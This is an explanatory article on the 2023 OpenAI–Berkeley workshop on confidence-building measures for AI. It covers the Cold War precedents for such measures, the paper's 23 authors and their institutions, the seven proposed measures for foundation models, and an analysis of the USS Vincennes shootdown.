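# The 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley workshop on confidence-building measures for AI: origins, authors and framing

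## What are confidence-building measures, and who proposed them for AI before 2023?

In 2023, OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted the Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence workshop. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society looked for ways to stop a new kind of AI model from causing or worsening conflicts between states. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) set out the workshop's results that August.

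The workshop concerned foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and people can then adapt to many different tasks. OpenAI, for instance, made ChatGPT by adapting two foundation models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The participants proposed a remedy much older than these models, the confidence-building measure (CBM). A CBM is a step, usually voluntary, that helps rival states better understand each other's capabilities or intentions and so lowers the risk of a war that neither side wants.

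### How cautious states stumble into war

Suppose a state gathers 30,000 troops near a border for training. From the other side, the first days of a large exercise look much like the start of an invasion, so even a neighbour that wants peace has reason to call up its reserves. The first state sees the reserves moving and becomes alarmed in turn. Scholars call this pattern, in which each side's precautions frighten the other, the security dilemma. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a 2023 article, recommends confidence-building measures as one way out, because states that exchange information about their capabilities and intentions have less cause to suspect each other.

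Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are meant to reduce the risk of war by accident or misunderstanding, and do nothing to stop a government that has decided to attack. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe this purpose in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They write that after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow both recognised that war might come, but shared an interest in ensuring that it came only through a deliberate decision. Following the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, they sort CBMs into four groups: communication and information-sharing, inspections and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on military readiness and operations.

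### The hotline and the rules at sea

During the missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, and President John F. Kennedy had no quick way to reach each other. Maranzani reports for History.com that it took more than 12 hours to process a 3,000-word message from Khrushchev to Kennedy, and that a second message had arrived by then. On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet representatives in Geneva signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which set up a direct link between the two governments for emergencies.

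According to the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the hotline consisted of a transatlantic cable and radio telegraph circuits, to which the two sides added satellite circuits under a 1971 agreement. It gave a leader who had seen something alarming a fast way to ask about it before acting on a guess, without disclosing anything about either side's forces. The United States and China agreed on the same kind of channel for AI incidents in September 2026.

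American and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea and manoeuvred dangerously at close quarters, and any collision could have looked like the start of something worse. After talks that began in 1967, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. They accepted rules on dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, agreed on ways to announce the movements of submarines and surface ships, and undertook to consult regularly. In the CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre write of the agreement's "perceived success", and their caution is fair because nobody can know how many clashes it prevented.

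Later agreements have a mixed record. The United States and China signed two agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. India and China had CBMs for their disputed border but still fought there in 2020. Even so, both sides generally refrained from using firearms, as they had agreed in 1996 and 2005, and Horowitz and Scharre think this restraint probably kept the death toll down.

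### Notice of military exercises, 1975 and 1986

The rules on military exercises best show how much the details of a CBM matter, because the same 35 states wrote them twice. The first version is in *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), the closing document of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), whose members included the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other European state. The second is the Stockholm Document, which appears with a commentary in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986).

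| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that required notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops upwards |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European frontiers | Everything west of the Urals |
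| Very large exercises | No special rule | Above 40,000 troops, only if listed in the previous year's calendar; above 75,000, only if announced two years ahead |
| Inspection | None | On request, up to three a year in any one state |

In 1980, a state hosting a division-sized exercise of 20,000 soldiers had no duty to tell anyone about it. In 1988, the host had to list the exercise in a calendar sent to all the other states by 15 November of the previous year, give them written notice 42 days ahead, and invite each of them to send up to two observers. A neighbour that still had doubts could demand an inspection. The host then had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. A team of up to four could inspect for 48 hours, from the ground, the air or both. The host could keep the team out of sensitive sites, but it could not refuse the visit by disputing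 the reasons for it.

Snap exercises, which commanders hold without warning their troops, left a gap because states had to give notice only when the exercise began. The rule on very large exercises narrowed this gap by barring states from fielding more than 40,000 troops in an exercise they had not listed the year before. A surprise attack under cover of training needs about that many troops.

Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, wrote about both documents for the OSCE, the conference's successor organisation. He reports that under the Helsinki rules, states gave notice of 72 large manoeuvres between 1975 and 1986, and foreign observers attended 47 of them under tight restrictions. States also announced 53 smaller exercises, and observers attended 19. Richter calls this limited and selective. The figures cover only announced manoeuvres, so they don't show how many went unannounced.

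States agreed to stronger rules only after relations had begun to improve. Delegates spent the first eighteen months of the Stockholm conference arguing over whether to agree on declarations, as the Soviet side wanted, or on concrete steps, as NATO wanted. A substantial result looked possible only in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspections on its own soil. Richter credits Mikhail Gorbachev's change of policy and concludes that states could strengthen the early measures once they had a general understanding about détente. This history gives reason to doubt that CBMs will create trust where there is none, since distrustful states managed only the weak Helsinki measures and adopted more demanding ones when distrust was already receding.

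### Where arms control begins

Horowitz and Scharre define arms control as agreements to forgo developing, producing, fielding or using certain weapons. A CBM instead changes what rivals know. The Stockholm Document, for example, did not limit how many tanks a state could own, but required it to notify the other states when 300 or more would take part in an exercise together.

The difference matters because limits on weapons need checking, and checking carries a security risk. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that one side must reveal information to prove that it is complying, and that this information may show the other side where to strike. With a voluntary CBM, a state can choose how much to reveal, but the measure is less reliable. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a framing paper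 for the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR, lists selective implementation, deception and reversals after a change in domestic politics among the common problems.

In practice, the line between confidence-building measures and arms control is blurry. The Open Skies Treaty is binding, but its purpose is to let members observe one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. The Stockholm rule on exercises above 40,000 troops restricted what armies could do as well as informing their neighbours. People at the time also mixed the two categories. Kennedy (1963) welcomed the hotline as a practical step in "arms control and disarmament", and *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the 1986 result as the first arms control agreement since the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers.

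### Proposals for AI, 2020 to 2022

Military AI adds a new form of the old guesswork about why another country's forces acted as they did. If an uncrewed ship fires on a foreign patrol, the patrol's government has to work out whether someone ordered the shot, the software followed its instructions in a situation nobody had foreseen, or the software failed. Software is also harder to inspect than tanks, which can be counted, because it isn't visible from outside the ship.

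In February 2020 Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of China's People's Liberation Army made an early call for CBMs between the United States and China, including on military AI, and cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example. That September Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) made the case at article length in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that states cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of warfare until armies have fought with it, and that talks modelled on those of the Cold War could help states learn sooner and at less risk. They also examined the conditions that had produced the early CBMs and concluded that copies would probably fail today unless states adapted them. According to Puscas, they thought states could add further measures, but only if the first ones built trust.

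The longest list of options is in the January 2021 CNAS report, where Horowitz and Scharre offered them for discussion without endorsing any. Some are general, such as a code of conduct, direct talks between armed forces, or meetings of academics from rival countries. Others address the technology's unreliability. Horowitz and Scharre feared that competition would push armies to cut testing short, so they suggested that governments publish how they test military AI, without technical details, and agree on common standards. For nuclear weapons, the options include an agreement that only humans make launch decisions and another that bans uncrewed bombers, submarines and other launch platforms.

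Their best-known suggestion is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", a version of the 1972 naval agreement for uncrewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. States would agree on how these machines should behave when they meet, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and keep a military channel open for questions, perhaps with a hotline. Rivals could check compliance by watching what the machines do, without seeing their code. A state could also begin alone by declaring that its machines will fire only if fired upon, and if every state did the same, no machine would fire first.

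Horowitz and Scharre saw two difficulties. First, countries will follow the rules only while they gain nothing by breaking them. Their example is the submarines of the First World War, which could not obey the existing law on capturing ships without surfacing and exposing themselves; unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Second, helping a rival test its AI properly also helps it build better weapons. CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the proposal in January 2022 alongside Beijing's own position paper on regulating military AI.

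*How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021), published on 12 January 2021, the same day as the CNAS report, proposed the idea to the incoming American administration. Horowitz and Kahn argued that Washington could work with others to reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict and still pursue military leadership. In *The Washington Quarterly* that autumn, they distinguished three ways in which AI could cause trouble, which Shoker and colleagues later adopted. In an accident, the system malfunctions. In inadvertent escalation, leaders or operators use a system badly and make a tense situation worse. Unintentional conflict arises when nobody can predict what the algorithms will do, so states fail to make their intentions clear to each other.

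The idea entered official advice in March 2021 with the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had appointed under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commissioners advised the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to seek the same pledge from Russia and China, and to hold a strategic dialogue with both countries. Horowitz and Scharre disclosed at a panel that week that they had been consultants to the commission (CNAS, *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021). Horowitz also explained there why he preferred CBMs to formal limits on such a general technology: "it's not like we had arms control for electricity".

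Caution was only part of the commission's message. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the panel that in other chapters the commission urged the Pentagon to prepare for AI as fast as possible, and that several readers had taken the whole report to favour autonomous weapons. *Imaginaries of omniscience*, a critical study of the Pentagon's plans for AI, goes further, arguing that the commissioners treated every known weakness of the technology as a reason to invest more in it and never seriously considered leaving some of it unbuilt.

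Puscas's framing paper of December 2022 brought the subject to the United Nations. It launched a project in two phases, first a survey of the risks of military AI and then talks with governments and others about which CBMs were realistic. Puscas thought a blanket ban on the technology was unfeasible. Puscas also thought the existing UN talks on autonomous weapons were too narrow, because they dealt mainly with selecting and attacking targets, and a navigation error that sends a drone over a tense border can also start a crisis. UNIDIR published the survey as *AI and International Security* (2023). Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence. A Multilateral Perspective* later reported on a workshop and surveys with national representatives.

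All these authors focused mainly on systems that armed forces would own and operate. Puscas justified this focus by saying that more people were already working on the safety of civilian AI. The framing paper appeared less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its examples were still drones, air defences and military logistics. Horowitz and Scharre included one civilian measure, joint research on AI safety, which they compared to the American–Soviet space mission of 1975. Within this circle, CNAS's April 2022 commentary *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* came closest to the later workshop's concern. It called on the two governments to guard against AI accidents, citing the "dramatic capabilities" that laboratories in both countries kept unveiling.

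## Who convened the workshop, and who wrote the proceedings?

Sarah Shoker and Andrew Reddie led the workshop and the paper that followed. Shoker headed OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, and Reddie had founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab in 2022.

### OpenAI's Geopolitics Team

In the February 2026 essay *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker recalls joining OpenAI in 2021 and leading the team for about three years. According to Lawfare's contributor biography, *Sarah Shoker*, the team studied the effect of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) on international security and global stability.

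The team was part of OpenAI's policy research group. Husanjot Chahal, a researcher on the team who co-authored the proceedings, said the group studied OpenAI's current and possible effects on the world and recommended policies for advanced AI. It wrote for people inside and outside the company. Shoker, for example, often gave feedback on OpenAI's rules for military use of its models.

### The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

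Reddie's lab belongs to a Berkeley institute founded by Janet Napolitano, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security. The charity Founders Pledge reports in *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* that it gave $1.86 million to start the lab so that its researchers could study catastrophic risks from new military technologies. The charity expected them to work on CBMs for AI, among other topics, and noted that lab affiliates had already worked with UNIDIR on CBMs for military AI.

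Founders Pledge also thought the lab would criticise government programmes more freely than research centres that depend on government funding. But according to the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance's *BISG Annual Report 2024* (2024), the lab trained American military and security officials in crisis exercises, and its parent institute signed a research agreement with the FBI in April 2023.

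Reddie came to AI from the study of weapons. Reddie's profile at the University of California's IGCC lists research on nuclear policy, cybersecurity and wargaming, and fellowships at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, two of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Reddie's 2019 dissertation, *Governing Insecurity*, examined why agreements to restrict military technology differ widely in their design and in how well states keep them, which existing theory did not explain. Reddie built a dataset of such agreements to test whether four features affected compliance: the type of agreement, its membership, its arrangements for verification, and whether it had an expiry date.

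The proceedings cite the dissertation only once, in a long footnote on why states join arms control agreements. The footnote supports a statement that the participants did not know what would persuade different states to adopt CBMs.

### The earlier report on nuclear command

A more direct forerunner, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), came out in February, the month of the workshop. It examined what might happen if states built AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and launch orders from them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, published the report, and the US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored it.

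The research included interviews, panel discussions and a table-top exercise, in which participants talk through their responses to an imagined crisis. The players trusted human advisers more than AI tools that offered the same kind of support. They also knew too little about AI to judge the tools. Wehsener and colleagues could not tell whether more knowledge of AI or access to experts would better help policymakers judge such tools.

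They saw little prospect of full arms control for AI. The treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles had collapsed, and major powers were reluctant to restrict their own technology. States were also unsure how military AI would benefit or harm them, which gave them less reason to negotiate. It was also unclear whether an agreement should cover the technology itself or particular uses of it.

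The report recommended CBMs instead, in four groups:

- promises to renounce or limit AI in certain weapons and military systems
- shared standards for safe and responsible use
- better communication in a crisis, including hotlines
- education for policymakers and diplomats

Three of the report's four authors, Alexa Wehsener, Reddie and Leah Walker, later signed the proceedings. The fourth, Philip Reiner, commented on a draft, as did Horowitz's co-author Lauren Kahn. Hotlines and the worry that policymakers do not understand the technology both reappear in the proceedings. Promises to renounce or limit AI are not among the measures the workshop identified.

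### From workshop to paper

Shoker and colleagues do not date the workshop in the proceedings, but the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance places it in February 2023. Neither the proceedings nor the hosts' later accounts give its location or attendance.

Participants heard presentations, then split into breakout groups, also called sandbox groups, to design possible measures. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that September, Reddie, Shoker and Walker wrote that participants drew on personal experience, historical cases and CBMs from other fields.

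The paper came out nearly six months after the workshop and refers to events from the intervening period. It cites OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4, which was not yet public when the participants met, for the danger that models could supply information about building weapons. It also mentions promises AI companies made to the White House that summer. Most of its notes on web sources are dated between 17 and 28 July. According to the paper's submission record, Shoker posted it to arXiv, an open repository for research papers, on 1 August and replaced it with a second version two days later.

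Because the proceedings are not minutes, a reader can trace a point to the workshop only where the text uses "participants noted" or "participants suggested". Other points could come from the discussion or from the months of drafting.

In May 2023 the White House announced a public test of several companies' models at the DEF CON hacking conference. The test resembled the workshop participants' proposal for collaborative red teaming, in which people from different organisations deliberately try to make a model fail or show dangerous abilities. The authors call the resemblance coincidental, and the workshop did take place three months before the announcement. But all four companies with staff among the authors also joined the White House event, so the two ideas may have had a common origin.

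### The 23 authors

OpenAI's page for the paper lists every author with an affiliation.

| Institution | Authors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shoker, Brundage, Chahal, Hickey, O'Keefe | 5 |
| Anthropic | Favaro, Sellitto | 2 |
| Hugging Face | Lambert, Rajani | 2 |
| Microsoft | Young | 1 |
| University of California, Berkeley, including the lab | Reddie, Barrington, Booth, Gupta, Hecla, Kumar, Walker | 7 |
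| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Depp, Drexel | 2 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Konaev, Lohn | 2 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Trager | 1 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Wehsener | 1 |

Of the 23 authors, ten worked for companies, seven were at Berkeley, and six came from think tanks and research centres. Twelve were from OpenAI or Berkeley. CSET, which employed two of the others, described the paper as a multi-organization report led by OpenAI and the Berkeley lab. None of the authors worked for Google, which was by then a major developer of foundation models.

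No author lists a government affiliation, although government representatives attended the workshop. They may be among the participants who chose to remain anonymous, or they may have signed under another affiliation. Ritwik Gupta, for instance, is listed in the paper under Berkeley, but by late September 2023 was also deputy director of autonomy at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

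No author lists a Chinese institution either. All the listed institutions have their headquarters in the United States except the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is British. This is a serious gap in a paper about reassuring rivals, because Chinese officials may see a trap in a measure that Americans consider harmless. The proceedings rely on outside researchers to explain why the Chinese military refused an American hotline call in February 2023. Chinese participants may have attended anonymously, but nothing in the proceedings indicates that they did.

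### How far the authors agreed

Shoker and Reddie are listed first, in order of contribution, and the other 21 authors follow alphabetically. The paper's notes credit both leaders with research, organising the workshop and setting the paper's direction, but only one of them with writing. OpenAI's page credits both with writing.

The other authors may have done much less, since someone could qualify as an author by sharing ideas at the workshop, writing, or giving editorial feedback. The notes do not list which of these each author did. According to the notes, the paper's claims do not represent the views of any author's organisation, so Anthropic's two employees did not commit Anthropic to anything, nor did Shoker commit OpenAI.

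The proceedings report no votes and do not explain how the authors chose among the groups' proposals. They often attribute a point to "some" or "several" participants, but they do specify that two groups independently compared a possible AI body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a comparison they call potentially problematic. The 23 people who put their names to the paper may not have each favoured every measure in it.

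The companies' influence is harder to judge. The proceedings recommend crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards (developers' public documents on a system's uses, limits and test results), labels for AI-generated content, joint red teaming and table-top exercises, and shared safety data and tests. None of these would restrict what a company may build or who it may sell to. OpenAI was already publishing system cards, and the authors observe that commercial labs are often willing to share safety research because they can do so without revealing how to improve a model's performance.

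The list suits companies, but that does not show that they dictated it. CBMs generally involve sharing information more often than restraint, and academics working alone might have produced much the same list. The authors also criticise developers for often publishing system cards on websites that policymakers rarely visit, in language that outsiders struggle to follow, and warn that outsiders cannot easily verify the contents. They say companies may avoid labelling AI images for fear of alienating customers. However, the report on nuclear command, which had three of the same authors but none from an AI company, did include limits on use. The change may reflect the companies' presence, or the move from nuclear systems to general-purpose models, where it is harder to say what uses a state should renounce.

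### The hosts after 2023

In their September summary, Reddie, Shoker and Walker acknowledged that they were not the first to propose CBMs for AI. They wanted to widen the discussion from military systems to risks that arise when both civilians and soldiers adopt AI. They also conceded that none of the measures yet had an implementation plan. Such a plan would need a timetable, a division of work between governments and companies, and named staff with the authority to run the measure.

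Talks between officials and companies continued on 25 October, when Mallory Stewart, the State Department's head of arms control, met AI developers and security experts in San Francisco to discuss AI safety, possible arms control and CBMs. Wehsener's employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, hosted the meeting, according to its *IST Hosts Convening on Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The meeting was private, and participants were not allowed to attribute what they heard.

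Reddie still directed the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab in June 2026, when it released the podcast episode *Key Takeaways from Anthropic's Year-long Cyber Threat Map*. Shoker led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, then moved to two other teams at the company before leaving in June 2025. The 2026 essay does not mention what became of the Geopolitics Team.

According to the essay, OpenAI prohibited all military use of its models when Shoker arrived in 2021 and kept that ban until 2024. OpenAI's five authors therefore wrote about military risks in 2023 while their employer's rules kept it out of the defence market. The defence products that the proceedings cite as examples came from two other American firms, Palantir and Scale AI. In 2024 OpenAI replaced the ban with wording that Shoker thinks gives very few specifics.

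Shoker makes the same complaint about OpenAI's rivals, arguing that the leading AI companies have no coherent policies on military use and keep their rules vague to preserve executives' options. One example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's openly available models. An OpenAI spokesperson said in February 2026 that the trial would have to comply with the company's usage policy. Shoker points out that the policy could permit or forbid the tool in the trial, which turned spoken commands into digital ones, depending on whether such a tool counts as part of a weapon.

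That same month the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI agreed, but Anthropic resisted. Shoker thinks the phrase leaves the government wide latitude, because American officials have stretched the law before. The essay also raises concerns about Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that weapons that operate without human supervision might become acceptable in some cases once the technology was reliable enough. Shoker reads this as looser than existing American policy, but hopes to have misunderstood it.

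These are one former employee's opinions, and Shoker says that they draw only on public reporting, but Shoker had advised on such rules as an employee. The opinions also bear on the 2023 proceedings, in which Shoker and colleagues proposed that organisations publish their procedures for buying and approving AI systems, or at least name the people who approve worrying capabilities. If Shoker's account of the companies is right, a foreign government reading their usage policies in early 2026 could not reliably tell which military uses they allowed.

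## How did the authors define the measures, and why did they think them suited to foundation models?

Shoker and colleagues define confidence-building measures in the abstract as "actions that reduce hostility, prevent conflict escalation, and improve trust between parties", and in the introduction as "measures that address, prevent, or resolve uncertainties among states". The introduction's wording comes from a project on the Taiwan Strait at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. This definition allows for measures that are informal, taken by one side alone, or carried out by people outside government.

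The abstract's definition covers almost anything that improves relations between rivals. The narrower CSIS definition requires a measure to address something one state doesn't know about another. A hotline meets both definitions. But suppose an American and a Chinese company share test questions to stop their models from helping terrorists build a bomb. This may improve trust, but neither government would learn much about the other's armed forces, so the exchange fits the abstract's definition better.

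The quotation in the proceedings also differs slightly from the text on CSIS's project page, *Confidence-Building Measures*. It includes a phrase about trust among "erstwhile adversaries" that is not on the page. "Erstwhile" means "former", so the phrase suits present-day rivals poorly.

### Which risks the workshop covered

Participants concentrated on three harms: human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and escalation caused by misperceptions that foundation models make worse. Most of the measures address misperception, while shared safety data mainly address weapons. The authors name human rights abuses at the outset but offer no measure aimed mainly at them.

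Horowitz and Kahn distinguished accidents, inadvertent escalation and unintentional conflict, and one language model could lead to all three. Suppose an army uses it to summarise drone footage. If its summary includes missile launchers that aren't there, that is an accident. If a commander who knows the model is unreliable uses it anyway and puts troops on alert, that is inadvertent escalation. And if nobody can predict what the model will recommend, a neighbouring country can no longer infer the army's intentions from its moves, which may lead to unintentional conflict. Better testing would help prevent false reports, but the neighbour would need a way to contact the other side directly when it can't interpret the army's moves.

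Shoker and colleagues mostly left out cyber risks because lawyers and diplomats were already working on them. They point to the Tallinn Manuals, which examine how international law applies to cyber operations, and to a UN expert group's norms for how states should behave. But they do suggest, for example, adding foundation models to Locked Shields, NATO's annual cyber defence exercise.

### The measures and their categories

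The abstract counts six measures and the introduction lists seven. The only difference is that the abstract combines red teaming and table-top exercises.

| Measure | What it tells the other side | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Who or what caused an action, and which actions a state will not tolerate | Governments |
| Incident sharing | Which failures, misuses and dangerous abilities have appeared | Companies and governments, perhaps through a third party |
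| Model, transparency and system cards | What a model is for, its limits and its test results | Developers, including those of defence systems |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Whether AI made or altered something, and sometimes which model | Developers, and governments for their own material |
| Collaborative red teaming | What dangerous abilities testers can find in a model | Companies, governments and outside experts |
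| Table-top exercises | How the other side would respond in a crisis | Governments, or unofficial delegates |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Which requests a model should refuse, and how well it does so | Mainly developers |

The authors sort the measures into four categories: communication and coordination, observation and verification, cooperation and integration, and transparency. They say they drew on a list from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. That list, in *Military confidence building measures*, has five headings. The authors kept three, dropped training and military constraint, and added transparency.

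The authors leave out training, but this changes little because they acknowledge that table-top exercises could count as training. The omission of military constraint matters more. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs uses that category for steps such as limiting the number of weapons in use and taking weapons off alert. Leaving it out is consistent with the workshop's list, which contains no promises to limit AI.

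The proceedings briefly discuss observation and verification but assign no measure to it. The authors explain that efforts to detect misuse of AI have focused on hardware, because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. They think controls on chips will probably not be enough, since people can adapt openly available models or pay for access to commercial ones. They also cite three weapons treaties as having third-party verification, but one of these, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectorate. Another part of the proceedings, on sharing policies and procedures, describes what amounts to an eighth measure, but it appears in neither list.

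### The argument for CBMs

Shoker and colleagues start their argument from history, writing that misperception played a prominent causal role in both World Wars, in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and in the more recent wars in Iraq and Syria. They also mention nuclear false alarms and civilian aircraft that armed forces shot down by mistake. The list of wars is too sweeping, since some began with deliberate attacks, such as Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939. The false alarms and the aircraft are better evidence, because someone acted, or nearly acted, on a false belief that the right information might have corrected.

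Some participants pointed out that accurate information can be dangerous too. States often hold back because they distrust their own intelligence about a rival. If machine learning improved sensors enough to reveal submarines, a state could no longer count on its own submarines surviving a first strike and hitting back. The authors reply that accurate information generally favours stability. This is plausible, but the exceptions mean a CBM has to be selective. A state can more safely explain why its drone crossed a border than reveal where its submarines are.

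The authors then argue that foundation models add to two kinds of doubt. The first is about whether content is authentic. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The authors expect fakes that can hold a conversation, and series of fakes released between real events to build up a false history. Watermarks, which are hidden marks in a model's output, offer only partial protection. Compressing an image removes some of them, and a forger can use a model that adds no watermark or add one to a genuine recording to discredit it. Provenance records, which attach an item's origin and editing history to it, may help more when governments use them to vouch for their own statements.

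Autonomous weapons had already raised the other doubt, which is whether a person or a machine made a decision. In 2021 a UN report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya as an autonomous weapon used in combat. Experts argued over the description because outsiders could not easily tell how much a human operator had controlled. A language model that summarises intelligence or suggests targets would make this even harder, since its influence on an officer leaves no trace on the battlefield. A hotline would let the other side ask, but the answer would be useful only if the state using the model knew what had happened.

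The authors also argue that treaty forums are poorly placed to deal with this. The UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons cover things that states have classed as weapons, and a text generator is not obviously one. UNIDIR (2024) notes that CBMs were on the timetable of the UN's expert talks on autonomous weapons in both 2023 and 2024, but those talks were still about weapons. The authors' own reason for leaving out cyber risks is a better counterexample, because in that field a UN group did write norms for how states use software. The authors claim only that CBMs can accompany UN work, not that they should replace it.

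They see CBMs as easier to adopt and more flexible than treaties. Fewer parties have to agree, and a reluctant government can join without staking its full credibility. States can start small, then revise or abandon a measure. This flexibility matters for foundation models because developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training. A treaty that listed forbidden abilities in 2023 could have been out of date by the next major release.

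This is the strongest part of the case, but it applies better to some measures than to others. Two governments can set up a hotline by themselves, but incident sharing needs money, a trusted third party and staff to check the reports. Participants also had not settled what would count as an incident. They distinguished a model's new dangerous abilities, such as designing a biochemical agent, from people's large-scale misuse of it, such as a disinformation campaign. Companies and governments would have to agree on such definitions before they could compare reports, and reaching that agreement would be much like negotiating a treaty.

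It is also unclear how much agreement CBMs need before they can start. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs calls CBMs "voluntary by definition" in its principles and says that states do not necessarily need a shared assessment of their security situation. Workshop participants, however, thought that a successful hotline might require shared values about the risks of foundation models. The Taiwan Strait project supports their caution, since it shows that an informal measure can run into the same political dispute as a treaty. CSIS reports that Beijing and Taipei both endorsed the idea of CBMs but made little progress, and that Beijing wanted agreement on "one China" first.

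#### Sharing safety without sharing performance

States dislike revealing their capabilities, so the authors looked for information that rivals could exchange without helping each other, and chose safety research. In their example, a model's ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to give details for building a bomb is a safety measure. They argue that because the two come from different research, developers can share their safety work without sharing their capabilities.

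But the authors weaken this argument when they write that red teaming a foundation model often means "capability discovery". If testers find that a model can help design a toxin, that is a safety finding, but a rival who sees it also learns what the model can do. Training from human feedback raises a similar problem. The authors credit it with making public models safer, but it also makes models better at following instructions, which is a gain in performance. The fact that a model can become more capable without becoming safer does not mean that a developer can always explain how to make a model safer without giving away anything else.

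The claim holds in a narrower form. Companies can share questions that a model should refuse, provided the questions draw on public science. The authors recommend starting with such questions, and note that American export rules restrict some weapons-related information, so many companies already test only with material outside those rules. Tools for labelling AI content are also fairly safe to share. Detailed results from tests for dangerous abilities would be the most informative to a worried government, but they are riskier to share.

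#### States and companies

The last step in the argument is that companies must take part, because most developers of foundation models are not governments. Reddie, Shoker and Walker call companies' inclusion essential. But the authors distinguish CBMs from domestic regulation because CBMs deal with relations between states, yet they give companies much of the work. They even note that some of their suggestions are already being developed as consumer protections.

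The two positions are compatible if governments learn something from company disclosures. Participants warned that policymakers may not know what models in their own countries can do, and a diplomat in that position cannot reassure anyone. A system card could therefore help a government's own officials first and foreign officials afterwards. But the card would describe the company's product, and a foreign government may worry more about a version that the armed forces have modified. The authors suggest that cards for defence systems should cover the danger of relying too much on those systems. A company would probably need the military's consent to publish such a card, so the private sector cannot carry out this measure alone.

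The authors acknowledge that they had little direct evidence. They describe the risks from foundation models as "currently nascent or empirically unconfirmed" and use examples from what they call adjacent technologies. One is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, in which ten sailors died after the crew misunderstood new touchscreen controls. Such cases show that people can misuse complicated equipment under pressure, but they do not show how often a language model would cause a crisis.

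### Iran Air Flight 655

The authors' most detailed example is from 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missile control. In the authors' account, Aegis mistook the airliner for a military aircraft and later identified it correctly, but the crew kept to the first identification. They also say that the captain of a nearby ship, USS Sides, recognised the plane as civilian but trusted Aegis over human judgement and did not speak up. They conclude that people trust machines too much and are reluctant to challenge their decisions.

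Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, concluded instead that Aegis "functioned as designed" in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The system's data showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending an identification signal of a kind that both civilian and military aircraft use.

The crew made mistakes in reading the data and passing it on. One operator saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The airliner never sent that code. The operator's equipment was still set to receive signals from Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, and probably picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground there. Shortly before the captain decided to fire, another crew member reported that the plane was descending,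 although the console showed it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit what they expect. The officer advising the captain passed on the report of a descent without checking the screen, and later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them."

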